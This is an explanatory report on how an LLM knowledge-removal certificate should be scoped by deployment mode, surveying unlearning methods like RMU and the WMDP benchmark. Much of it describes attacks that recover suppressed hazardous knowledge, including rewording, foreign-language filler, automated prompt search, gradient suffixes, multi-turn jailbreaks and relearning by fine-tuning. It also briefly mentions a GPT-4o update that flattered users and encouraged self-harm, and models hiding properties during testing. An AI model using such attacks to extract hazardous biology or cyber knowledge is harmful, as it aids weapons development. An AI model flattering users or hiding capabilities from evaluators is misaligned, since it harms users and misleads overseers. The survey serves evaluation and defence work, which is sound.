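# What a knowledge-removal certificate must cover under API, fine-tuning and open-weight access

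## What would a knowledge-removal certificate claim, and why would access matter?

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text. This text may include information the developer doesn't want users to have, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible or attacking a power grid. Developers can try to remove this knowledge from a finished model or prevent the model from learning it. A knowledge-removal certificate would be a statement by an auditor or regulator that a named model lacks specified knowledge. The claim would cover only attacks within stated limits. In the graded version, which is only a proposal, those limits would depend on how the developer makes the model available.

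### How knowledge gets into a model, and how developers try to get it out

A model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers, and the code that computes with them. Training sets the weights, starting with pretraining, the longest stage, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across trillions of words. The model learns most of what it knows during this stage. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training on a much smaller set of examples. Prompting, in which a user sends text and the model returns text, does not change the weights.

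Models don't store each fact in a fixed place in their weights, so developers can't look one up and delete it like a row in a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Developers therefore work indirectly. One approach is pretraining data filtering, leaving documents on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Several groups have sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI. A developer also may not find out that a filter failed until the end of a long training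 run.

Unlearning starts from the other end, with a model that has already trained on the material. A method that recurs throughout this literature is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations of the model being changed at a chosen layer and word $t$, and $h_0(t)$ for those of the original. RMU adjusts the weights to minimise

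$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous text}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a scaling factor. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers can extract little information from them. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Minimising this sum scrambles how the model processes hazardous text without necessarily erasing the facts.

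That gap is the difference between suppression and removal. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but does not appear in ordinary outputs. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their definition uses a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning process $U$ has removed the answer $Y$ if, apart from chance, the resulting weights would have been the same had the other answer been true. Formally, the mutual information between those weights and the answer is zero: $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$.

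Nobody can compute how much information about a set of facts remains in a real model's weights, but "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" describes a test for it. The test unlearns five batches of unrelated facts, fine-tunes the model on four of them, and then asks about the fifth. Training on the four batches teaches nothing about the fifth, so any answers that return must have been in the weights all along. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after each unlearning method tried, including RMU, so these methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

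Leaving documents out of the training data is also not enough to remove knowledge, because a model can infer facts that no training document states. Gray and Smith (2025) give an example in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. If one training document places Lucy at John's house on Saturday and another puts John's house in Washington, the model can work out where Lucy will be. A certificate about what people can get the model to answer would cover this inference, but one about the contents of the training data would miss it.

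### What the user controls in each deployment mode

A deployment mode is the way a developer makes a model available, and it determines what users can do to the model. With a closed API, the provider runs the model, and users can only send inputs and receive outputs. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another. A chat website offers much the same access.) With a fine-tuning service, the provider trains a copy of the model on a customer's data and hosts the result, without handing over the weights (the model's parameters). With open weights, anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it.

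| | Closed API | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can do | Send prompts, read outputs | Also choose the training data for a hosted copy | Run and alter the model in any way |
| Who holds the weights | Provider | Provider | Anyone |
| Filters | Provider checks prompts and outputs | Provider can also screen the training data | User can switch them off |
| Logs of use | Provider | Provider | No central record |
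| Withdrawal | Provider can patch or withdraw the model | Provider can also withdraw the customer's copy | Existing copies keep circulating |

The last row has a precedent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

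People who hold the weights can fine-tune the model, but they can also prune it (delete some of its weights), merge it with another, or alter its activations while it runs. All these changes to weights or activations are usually called tampering. A fine-tuning customer can tamper only by fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues point out that the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's training and just before deploying the model.

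### The WMDP test

A certificate needs a way to measure knowledge, and most research on hazardous subjects uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the abstract of the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* gives 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics instead of the most dangerous facts.

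When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point. The biology score of the larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. These models are old and weak by 2026 standards, but later results use the same scale. A score near 25% means the test detects no knowledge, and a rise back towards the starting score means an attack has worked.

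The score is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, whether it is high or low. A model that scores well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and the team had some support for reading it that way. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But a low score describes the model only at the time of the test, before anyone had tried to undo the unlearning.

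### The claim, written out

To cover those attempts, a certificate has to name five things:

- $K$, the knowledge in question, together with the test that measures it
- $\theta$, the exact model, identified by its weights
- $A$, the attacks that the certificate covers
- $B$, the attack budget: the queries, data, training steps, compute or money that the test allows the attacker
- $\tau$, the pass mark, the highest score that still counts as lacking the knowledge

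The claim is then

$$\text{for every } a \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B: \quad \mathrm{score}_K(a(\theta)) \le \tau ,$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model as the attacker has it after the attack, whether coaxed by a prompt or retrained. Suppose that $K$ is biosecurity as WMDP measures it, $\theta$ is the unlearned Yi-34B, $A$ is all text prompts, $B$ is 10,000 queries and $\tau$ is 35%. (The last two figures are invented for illustration.) Plain questioning yields 30.7%, so the model survives the weakest attack in $A$. The auditor's work is to look for a stronger one.

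Testing cannot fully support the words "for every", because nobody can try all prompts and a failed search may only have been a poor one. An auditor can report the best attack found within the budget and how hard the team looked. One expert at the roundtable that Gray and Smith describe similarly said that people often treat removal as a yes-or-no matter, but tests of behaviour yield only likelihoods.

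*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) already uses a similar worst-case definition. Under that definition, unlearning succeeds if the rate of target-related outputs stays below a threshold under the worst permitted transformation of the queries. The formula above extends the worst case from queries to anything in $A$, including changes to the weights.

In machine learning theory, "certified unlearning" is an established term for removing the influence of particular training data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual standard, under which a model that has unlearned some data must be statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without it. Most algorithms with such a guarantee assume a convex loss, which roughly means that training cannot settle in a minimum worse than the best one. Large language models do not satisfy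 this assumption. The guarantee also concerns training samples, whereas a regulator worried about weapons cares whether the model knows a subject, regardless of how it learned it.

### Why the attacks nest, and what follows

The sets of attacks in the three deployment modes fit inside one another:

$$A_{\text{prompt}} \subset A_{\text{fine-tune}} \subset A_{\text{open}} .$$

A customer of a fine-tuning service can still send prompts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat any training run that the service would perform, prompt the result, and go on to prune or merge it. Let $W(A, B)$ be the highest score that any attack in $A$ reaches within budget $B$. Adding attacks to a set can only raise its maximum or leave it alone, so

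$$W(A_{\text{prompt}}, B) \le W(A_{\text{fine-tune}}, B) \le W(A_{\text{open}}, B) .$$

A model that passes against open-weight attacks therefore also passes against API and fine-tuning attacks for the same $K$, $\tau$ and $B$, provided $B$ is measured in training steps or compute. If $B$ is in dollars, this implication can fail, because a fine-tuning service may sell a training run for less than attackers would pay to run it themselves. Passing against API or fine-tuning attacks does not imply passing against open-weight attacks.

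The three-level argument follows from this nesting and two premises. The certificate is meant to show a regulator what users could get out of the model, and users can mount only the attacks their access permits. On those premises, a closed model needs testing only against prompts, a model behind a fine-tuning service must also withstand limited training, and an open-weight model must withstand any kind of modification. If a closed model were tested against more than prompts, it could fail because of a weakness no customer can reach. Too narrow a test of an open model could pass it even though a hobbyist could restore the removed knowledge over a weekend.

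The second premise has problems at both ends of the scale. A closed model can become open through theft or a change of company policy while its old certificate remains in place. And since enough fine-tuning on enough data can teach a model anything, no open-weight model could pass with an unlimited budget $B$, so the meaning of a certificate at that level depends mostly on the budget.

There is also disagreement about whether access should set the standard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a graded scheme. Its "robustness ladder" runs from behavioural suppression through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, and matches each rung to an attacker with more access. But the paper also assigns rungs by subject. It requires only suppression for copyrighted text, while hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting because the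 people seeking it range from casual prompters to holders of the weights. A defender of the three access levels can fairly reply that a closed API admits only the prompters. Even the API level would be demanding, because by the paper's account suppression holds against casual questioning but fails against a determined, systematic search for prompts. The middle rung also fits a fine-tuning service poorly, because it assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture. A fine-tuning customer may not know this and can still train the model.

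How much access auditors should have is also disputed, and it need not match what users have. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks output tests as the audits that give the least assurance, because a model can pass them while still containing traces of the knowledge. That is a good reason to let auditors see the weights, but it does not show that a closed model with such traces should fail, unless some prompt can elicit them. An auditor with the weights could well find such a prompt sooner than a customer would.

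### What "removed" would hide

Suppose the certificate for the unlearned Zephyr-7B contained only the word "removed". A regulator could reasonably take it as permission to publish the weights, but the tests behind it would not support that. Li and colleagues state that fine-tuning after unlearning is outside their threat model and that their work does not address relearning in open models. "Removed" would therefore be defensible for a closed API but badly wrong for downloadable weights, and the certificate would not specify which kind of access it covered.

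It would also fail to distinguish a model from the product around it. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, shows how a deployment could pass an audit of the model's weights while its agent still leaks personal data from its context (the text in front of it) or from documents it retrieves. Better unlearning would not stop the agent from leaking data from these sources.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot prove a model lacks a property, because a model that hides the property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept such tests for narrow limits on capability but reject them for claims of bounded catastrophic capability. A score below $\tau$ on a named test, after named attacks, is a narrow limit, while "This model cannot help anyone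 build a weapon" is a claim of bounded catastrophic capability. The word "removed" can lead a reader to infer the second from the first.

### Whether anyone issues such a certificate

A brief search of the web and recent papers found no body that issues a knowledge-removal certificate or has proposed one graded by deployment mode, though EU and NIST texts already tie some safeguards to access. Companies do hold certificates for how they manage AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, have all obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, according to the think tank CEPA. This international standard, from December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks and respond to problems. The certification applies to the company's management system, so a company could hold it without having tested any model for hazardous knowledge.

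The closest research proposal is ExecCert, from *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026). It checks the actual file a developer plans to release against a contract fixed in advance, and in trials on four published unlearning methods it prevented some false releases. ExecCert measures removal against either the method's own mathematical guarantee or a model retrained without the deleted data, and does not account for how users will access the model. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the field cannot yet certify true removal for any deployed model. Demand may also be low, since the experts in Gray and Smith's account agreed in July 2025 that developers were not routinely using unlearning and mostly relied on filters.

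## What must removal withstand when users can only send prompts?

Removal that withstands prompting is hard to achieve and harder to demonstrate, even behind a closed API, because users can send any text they like. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta that many unlearning experiments use, processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. A user could therefore add any of $128{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{102}$, different 20-token strings to a question. The certificate's claim covers all of these strings, and anyone who finds one that brings the knowledge back can post it online for others to use.

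No auditor can try every prompt, so a test has to sample the kinds of input that have defeated unlearning before. The worst-case definition from Feng and colleagues needs a list of permitted transformations, and these kinds of input would also fill in that list.

### Rewording and changes of format

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They had another AI model rewrite WMDP's biology questions as dialogues, as poems, without technical terms or in other languages. In some trials they left the question alone and put irrelevant filler text in front of it. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After RMU, or after a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), it answered about 30%, and most rewordings barely moved either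 figure. But Hindi filler raised the ELM model to 57.3%, which restores

$$\frac{57.3-25}{66.5-25} \approx 78\%$$

of the original model's margin over guessing. English and Latin filler raised it to 39%. ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 had the same weakness to Hindi, with scores from 47% to 59%, while RMU on Zephyr stayed between 26% and 34% whatever the wording. The team left open why Hindi worked so well. An auditor who tried only dialogues and poems would have seen no score above 33% from the ELM version of Zephyr, and would have passed it at a mark of 35%.

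The score also depends on how the auditor marks invalid replies. The RMU model gave a valid letter in only 37% of its replies, and 39% of those were correct. If the auditor counts every invalid reply as wrong, the model scores 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Jang and colleagues instead credited each invalid reply with 25%. Several methods that resisted every rewording also damaged the model's general ability, so their low scores may partly reflect that damage.

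Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, assumed a weaker attacker, who only asks ordinary questions in different formats. They tried to make models forget 200 famous people, then asked about those people in four ways: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. They measured how much unlearning reduced the model's probability of giving the right answer. The results for Llama 3 (8B) were as follows.

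| Unlearning method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| Concept redirection (the team's own) | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

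Rejection tuning trains the model on questions and answers until it replies that it doesn't know. The refusal seems tied to that format, so the model still picks the right option from a list almost as often as before. Gradient ascent trains on plain text and makes particular words less likely. This effect carries over to filling in a blank in a sentence, but much less to answering with a bare "B" or a row of single letters, because training never targeted those tokens. Concept redirection edits one layer so that the model treats one person as another. It did best in every column but was still far weaker on multiple choice than on plain questions.

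A certificate that relied on WMDP alone would cover only the multiple-choice column of this table. WMDP is also an imperfect multiple-choice test, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. A free-text version of the same questions would avoid both problems, but someone would have to judge the answers.

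*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring the model to chain several facts often recover more removed knowledge than direct questions do. This suggests that unlearning methods block the usual route to a fact but leave its connections to other facts in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered between 31% and 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, averaged over six methods, merely by emphasising key words in the question.

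### Other languages and longer inputs

Translation had little effect in Jang and colleagues' experiment, but studies focused on language have found large gaps. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning in one combination, fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to the knowledge closed as fully as the targeted one. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in three model families, forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken sharply across scripts. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning in French affected English more than the reverse, which is a problem for developers who unlearn only in English.

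The disagreement may come from the methods, since RMU scrambles activations and many others only lower the probability of certain words. It may also come from the models, since a small model that answers biology questions poorly in Bengali before unlearning will still do so afterwards, whatever the method. An auditor should therefore run each translated test on the original model too, and count a low score as evidence of removal only where the original scored well. Grading also needs care, because *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that many facts look forgotten when only exact answers count, even though the model's replies are still close in meaning.

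There is less evidence on long inputs, and it comes mostly from extended conversations and prompts containing many solved examples. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tried Crescendo, an attack that works towards its target over several turns. Crescendo raised the biology score of a Zephyr-7B model altered with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%, but recovered nothing from a Llama 3 model altered with another method. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved examples before each question. Models trained on filtered data resisted this less well than models altered by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts the activations on hazardous text.

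### Asking again, and searching automatically

Deployed models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Most unlearning tests switch this off and always take the likeliest token, which hides any answer that comes second. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what users would see if they kept asking. Their measure is the expected leakage of the worst of $k$ answers. To estimate it, they draw a larger number $n$ of answers and count the $c$ that leak. The chance that a random $k$ of those $n$ include a leak is

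$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

If 2 of 200 sampled answers leak, a user who sees 64 of those answers, chosen at random, has a 54% chance of seeing at least one leak. Leakage rose steeply with $k$, the number of answers the user sees, for almost every method tested.

One of their examples shows why such counts need a baseline. The question was which number would replace bus route 666 in a Polish town, according to a news article. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text at first, but gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. So did a model retrained without the article, presumably by guessing a nearby number. A leak is evidence of failed removal only if it appears more often than in a reference model, a comparable model that never trained on the material.

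*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for better prompts. A second, fairly small language model writes 1,500 variants of a question, the target model answers them, and a scorer rates how much each answer reveals. The second model then rewrites the best variants, and the search continues for at most five rounds and 4,220 prompts. On 100 WMDP biology questions, a Llama 3 model trained to say "I don't know" revealed the answer to 32% when asked directly, 66% within 1,000 repeated samples and 93% under the search. For a model altered by gradient difference, a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text while training on the rest, the figures were 21%, 24% and 31%. Neither standard forgetting scores nor the speed of relearning under fine-tuning predicted well which models would leak, so an auditor can't use them in place of the search.

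The 93% overstates how much knowledge was there. The search is given the right answer and the probability of each option. Even a model with no knowledge of biology will favour one of the four letters, and among thousands of prompts, some will make it favour the right one by chance. Rybak and colleagues also tested TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, where a lucky guess is less likely because the answers are full sentences. RMU leaked on 0.25% of those questions when asked directly, on 1.75% within 1,000 samples and on 16.5% under the search. Even there, the model that writes the prompts is given the answer and may include a hint. An auditor could control for both problems by running the same search on a reference model, or by developing prompts on some questions and testing them on others.

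### What BLADE's results cover

Some methods do well against prompts. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, introduced one that makes a model uncertain about the target text, stops once it is uncertain enough, and repairs other knowledge between steps. They tested it on TOFU with four types of attack, which they describe as black-box:

- **Altered questions.** With paraphrased and perturbed wording, BLADE had the best or joint-best combined score for forgetting and usefulness on the smaller of two models. A rival method, PDU, beat it in two of three settings on the larger one.
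- **Jailbreak templates.** Two stock phrasings meant to get around a refusal worked on 2% to 3% of questions, against 50% to 55% for the weakest method.
- **Membership inference.** This attack tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. It found no sign of leakage from BLADE.
- **Optimised suffixes.** A computer searched for a 20-token string to add to each question. It succeeded on between 0 and 2 of 25 questions, depending on how much the model had to forget.

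Only the altered questions and the jailbreak templates match what an API customer can do. The suffix search uses gradients, which measure how each change to the input would shift the output and can't be computed without the weights. Part of the membership test also needs gradients, and that attack doesn't extract any knowledge. Two jailbreak templates are a small sample, and zero successes on 25 questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 11%. The team did not test the removal of a whole field such as hazardous biology, and fine-tuning restored much of the forgotten material.

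A gradient search can be useful to an auditor of a closed model because the string it finds is ordinary text that anyone could send. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, such a search raised a Llama 3 model's biology score from 27.4% to 62.5%, where prompt-only attacks recovered nothing. Sending the string takes one query, so the model fails a certificate that covers every prompt within the budget. A provider could fairly object that no customer would have found the string. A certificate covering only prompts a customer could find would have to state that limit, and the auditor would then have to search without the weights.

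### Why the claim needs a query budget

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

Take $p = 0.1\%$. An auditor who tries 100 times will see nothing about 90% of the time. For a user who tries 1,000 times,

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 1-0.368 = 63.2\% .$$

As $n$ grows, this probability approaches 1 for any $p$ above zero. "Robust to prompting" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated number of queries.

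The formula applies to one question at a time, and averages mislead. In Rybak and colleagues' results, the model trained to say "I don't know" leaked on 50% of the WMDP questions within 10 samples. If every question had the same $p$, it would have leaked on $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, within 100 samples. The real figure was 58%, and it reached only 66% at 1,000. Some questions leak readily and others hardly ever, so an auditor should measure leakage at several budgets instead of extrapolating from one. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a curve for this purpose,

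$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma} ,$$

where $L_1$ is the leakage from a single answer and $\gamma$ describes how fast leakage grows with more attempts. A certificate could report both numbers.

The auditor also needs more attempts than the budget allows the attacker. Suppose the certificate guarantees that the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at a question is at most 5%. Then $p$ must be below about 0.005%. To show this with 95% confidence by sampling alone, the auditor needs about 58,000 attempts without a single success, or 58 times the budget. For a thousand questions, that is 58 million queries. This is affordable for a small model but expensive for a large one, and the result still covers only the prompts the auditor chose to repeat.

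A certificate has to state whether its query budget applies to each question or to the whole test, because 10,000 queries allow just over two complete REBEL searches, which would cover two questions. It should also state what counts as success. In these experiments the grader holds the answer key, whereas a real attacker with 1,000 replies has to work out which one is right. That may take minutes for a software exploit, because the attacker can run the code, but it could take months for a laboratory procedure unless the right answer is also the most common reply. Counting every leak is the cautious choice for a regulator, but it overstates what an uninformed attacker would gain.

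### Features that widen prompting

Some closed APIs also return token probabilities, the model's estimates for each possible next token. Jang and colleagues read these for the four answer letters and learned little more than they had from the answers alone. The probabilities are more useful for guiding a search for prompts that elicit the correct answer, because they show whether a new prompt has moved the model closer to it before the model's output changes. REBEL used them this way on WMDP.

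Another feature lets users write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The closest evidence comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who found that once the first token of a forgotten answer appears, the model produces the rest with high confidence. That token came up by chance in their experiment, but a user who can write the opening could supply it if they guessed it. The certificate should therefore list which features were on, and the auditor should test the most permissive settings the provider sells. Adding a feature later would call for a new test.

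### When the knowledge arrives with the prompt

A model can also answer from a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer.

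That resistance can be a safeguard or a fault, depending on the purpose. A company that has removed a customer's details from its model may well want the model to use them when the customer supplies them again. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats the resistance as a fault. On questions whose answers were in a long, noisy passage, a model altered by RMU scored 0.010 out of 1, while two other methods scored about 0.7. A modified version of RMU raised the score to 0.605.

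A removal certificate can reasonably leave out supplied documents. Answering from a page in the prompt shows that a model can read, and a test that forbids it would fail most capable models, including ones that never saw a hazardous document in training. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could usually have searched for it directly, so the model adds little. That argument weakens as models get better at finding scattered sources and combining them into a plan, which a novice could not easily do alone.

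A reference model helps show whether an answer came from the prompt or from the unlearned model's weights. If both models do equally well with the same prompt, the knowledge came from the prompt and the removal has not failed. If the unlearned model does much better, the prompt has revived something in its weights. The same comparison settles doubtful cases such as hints, key words and solved examples. A removal certificate should state that it excludes answers the user supplies, and a provider that builds search into its product would need a separate test with search switched on. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the model still being able to use information it is given, because a closed provider could give trusted users a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

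### Certifying the model or the service

Providers can add search and other features to a model, and most add filters. An auditor could test the model with these additions switched off, or test the whole service as customers use it. Filters can only remove answers, so a service that adds only filters will leak no more than its model. Search can add knowledge, so a service that includes it may leak more than its model. Passing one test therefore doesn't guarantee passing the other.

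For a closed API, the case for relying on filters is strong. Customers can reach the model only through them, the provider can update them without retraining, and the model keeps abilities that legitimate biologists need. Filters can also greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt draws out the knowledge 0.1% of the time and that a filter misses 1% of such answers. If the two failures are independent, the filter cuts the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds from 63% to about 1%. They may not be independent in practice, since a disguise that gets a question past the unlearning could also hide it from the filter. O'Brien and colleagues expect input filters to reduce successful attacks considerably but not to stop them all. Besides using filters to lower the success rate per attempt, $p$, a provider can lower the number of attempts,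 $n$, by suspending accounts that keep trying.

Testing a filtered model with prompts can certify only that the service blocks the knowledge, which is still in the weights. One gap in the filter can therefore expose the whole subject. Without changing the model, the provider might also sell it to some customers unfiltered, or loosen the filter next month because too many chemists complain. A service-level certificate would have to name the filter version, the customers covered and the changes that would invalidate the certificate.

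If a regulator cares only about what the public can get from a closed API, the service-level test is more relevant. But a provider might pass that test without unlearning anything, so passing it should not be called removal. A removal certificate applies to a model, so its test has to run with the filters off. A provider that can pass only with the filters on should get a certificate that describes blocking.

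## What must removal withstand when the provider sells fine-tuning?

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the model as well as query it, so removal has to survive some further training. The provider limits that training by offering only a menu of settings, and an auditor can use those limits to give "bounded training" a testable meaning.

### What the customer chooses

The provider decides which models customers may train. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe an attacker on such a service who can only upload data and observe the output. In practice customers get a few more controls. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the number of epochs (full passes through the data), a multiplier on the default learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the size of the adapter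 (a small set of extra weights that the service trains while the original weights stay fixed). Gemini customers can't set an exact learning rate, which Google Cloud accepts only for open-source models.

OpenAI also lets customers choose the training method. They can supply example answers for the model to imitate, supply pairs of better and worse answers, or have a grader reward good answers (reinforcement learning). Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same methods, along with settings for the number of epochs, the learning-rate multiplier and the batch size (the number of examples used in each update).

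OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The middle level of a graded certificate may therefore apply to fewer leading models than it would have a year ago, but it still matters for providers that keep selling fine-tuning.

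### Turning the menu into a budget

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples of up to 131,072 tokens each, in a file of at most 1 GB. The file size is usually the limit that bites. At about four characters per token, 1 GB holds some 250 million tokens, and the model may pass through them several times. If job $j$ contains $n_j$ tokens and runs for $e_j$ epochs, the training a customer buys over $J$ jobs comes to

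$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{J} n_j\,e_j .$$

Bounded training can then mean any data and any settings the provider offers, as long as $T$ stays below a stated number of tokens. The definition should include the settings because they can greatly change the effect of the same tokens. For example, a smaller batch gives more updates per epoch, and a higher learning rate makes each update larger.

Google's limit is too high to serve as that number. In an experiment described below, a small model learned what it knew about virology from about 40 million tokens of specialist text. A single Gemini job can include six times as much. A customer who already had that much virology text could teach the subject to a model that had never seen it, and no removal method could prevent this. An auditor could set a lower budget, but then the certificate would no longer cover everything customers can do, which was the reason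 for grading by access. The provider could solve this by capping jobs at the tested budget. Otherwise the certificate would have to exclude knowledge that the customer supplies, just as a prompting certificate can exclude answers that the user pastes in.

Google's limits apply to one dataset, not to everything a customer does. If a service lets customers start a new job from the result of an old one, training accumulates from job to job. Even without this, a customer can run ten jobs with different settings and keep the best copy. A customer with several accounts can run the same search while keeping each account under a per-customer limit. The budget therefore has to count jobs as well as tokens, and a per-customer cap gives little protection unless the provider can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

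### Separating recovery from teaching

If a model can answer questions about viruses after a customer has trained it on virology, the training may have restored the removed knowledge or taught it again from scratch. Deeb and Roger distinguish the two by training the unlearned model on four batches of removed facts and testing it only on a fifth, held-out batch. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then trained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, 157 per batch. They tried six learning rates and up to six epochs, and kept the best score.

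The team ran this mainly on Llama 3 (8B) in 2024, with facts such as the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each set so that general accuracy fell by no more than 5%. They defined the recovery rate as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}} .$$

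The recovery of at least 88% mentioned earlier is this ratio, which doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 64%, a model that had lost the facts would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 39%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 56%, or about 80% of the original margin over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU on the dates of events was strong enough to push general accuracy down to 25%, accuracy on the held-out facts still came back.

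Two controls support the test. In the first, the team invented people with random birthdays and split them into five batches. They trained a model that had never seen any of these people on four of the batches. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, so the four batches taught it little about the fifth. In the second, the team hid knowledge on purpose. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

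Deeb and Roger first reported that knowledge also came back on the birthdays dataset, but a reviewer found that it listed some names twice with different dates. After they fixed this, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to chance. They suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are stored less deeply than facts from pretraining and are easier to erase. They tried only one such dataset, so this remains a guess, but it is a reason for auditors to test knowledge from pretraining rather than invented facts that a developer added for the purpose of certification.

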